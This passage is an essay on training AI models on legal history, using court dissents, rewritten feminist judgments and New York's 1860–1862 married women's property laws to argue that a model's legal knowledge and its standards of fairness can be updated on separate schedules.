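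Judges who disagree with a ruling can publish a dissent, so the legal record preserves some arguments that lost. In *Thompson v. Thompson* (1910), the US Supreme Court held that a wife in Washington, D.C., could not sue her husband for beating her, although a statute let married women sue over injuries as freely as if they were single. Three justices dissented, arguing that the statute's plain wording allowed her suit. Most states later allowed such suits. A model trained only on the majority opinion would miss the dissent's argument, which was the better one.

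However, not all dissents anticipate later reforms. When the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women in 1937, Justice Sutherland dissented, arguing in part that women were now men's legal equals and needed no special protection in making contracts. A developer who wants a model to learn from some dissents and not others has to decide which ones were right. Dissents also come only from judges, and no judges were women in 1855.

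Rewritten judgments add the views of people who were not on the court. In a 2016 collection, feminist scholars and lawyers rewrote 25 Supreme Court opinions using only the law and knowledge available when each case was decided. That restriction makes the exercise valuable because the new opinions can show that the original judges had a choice. But the contributors and editors choose the standard, and a group with opposite views could produce its own collection. Twenty-five opinions would also have almost no effect on a model trained on millions of them unless the developer gave them extra weight.

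### When reform goes backward

Several of these remedies make a model more responsive to changes in the law, but a later change can take away rights that an earlier one granted. In 1860, New York's legislature gave wives the right to their earnings and mothers an equal right to guardianship of their children. In 1862, it left the right to earnings in place but repealed other parts of the act, including equal guardianship. A model that took its values from the latest statute would then have learned that mothers no longer deserved that right.

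Organized groups can also capture reform. A model that quickly adopts each new law as a statement of public values will drift toward the side that lobbies better, and that may well be landlords. Stability protects tenants because an old notice requirement stays in place until someone repeals it. It also lets people who can't pay a lawyer to check for changes every month rely on what they have learned about their rights. Valvoda and colleagues similarly value predictability and warn that errors can do great damage in fields such as land and contract law.

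But stability can also protect the strong, as it did when courts kept giving wives' wages to their husbands after 1860. Stability helps whoever the existing rule favors, so a developer can't protect weaker parties just by making a model quick or slow to change.

A model's account of the law can be updated on a different schedule from its standards of fairness. The account should change on the day a statute takes effect, with the earlier version kept and dated, while the standards should change only after people, including those the law burdens, have had a chance to object. In 1862, a chatbot updated this way would have told a New York mother that she no longer had an equal right to guardianship of her children, but the new statute alone would not have changed what it treated as fair.
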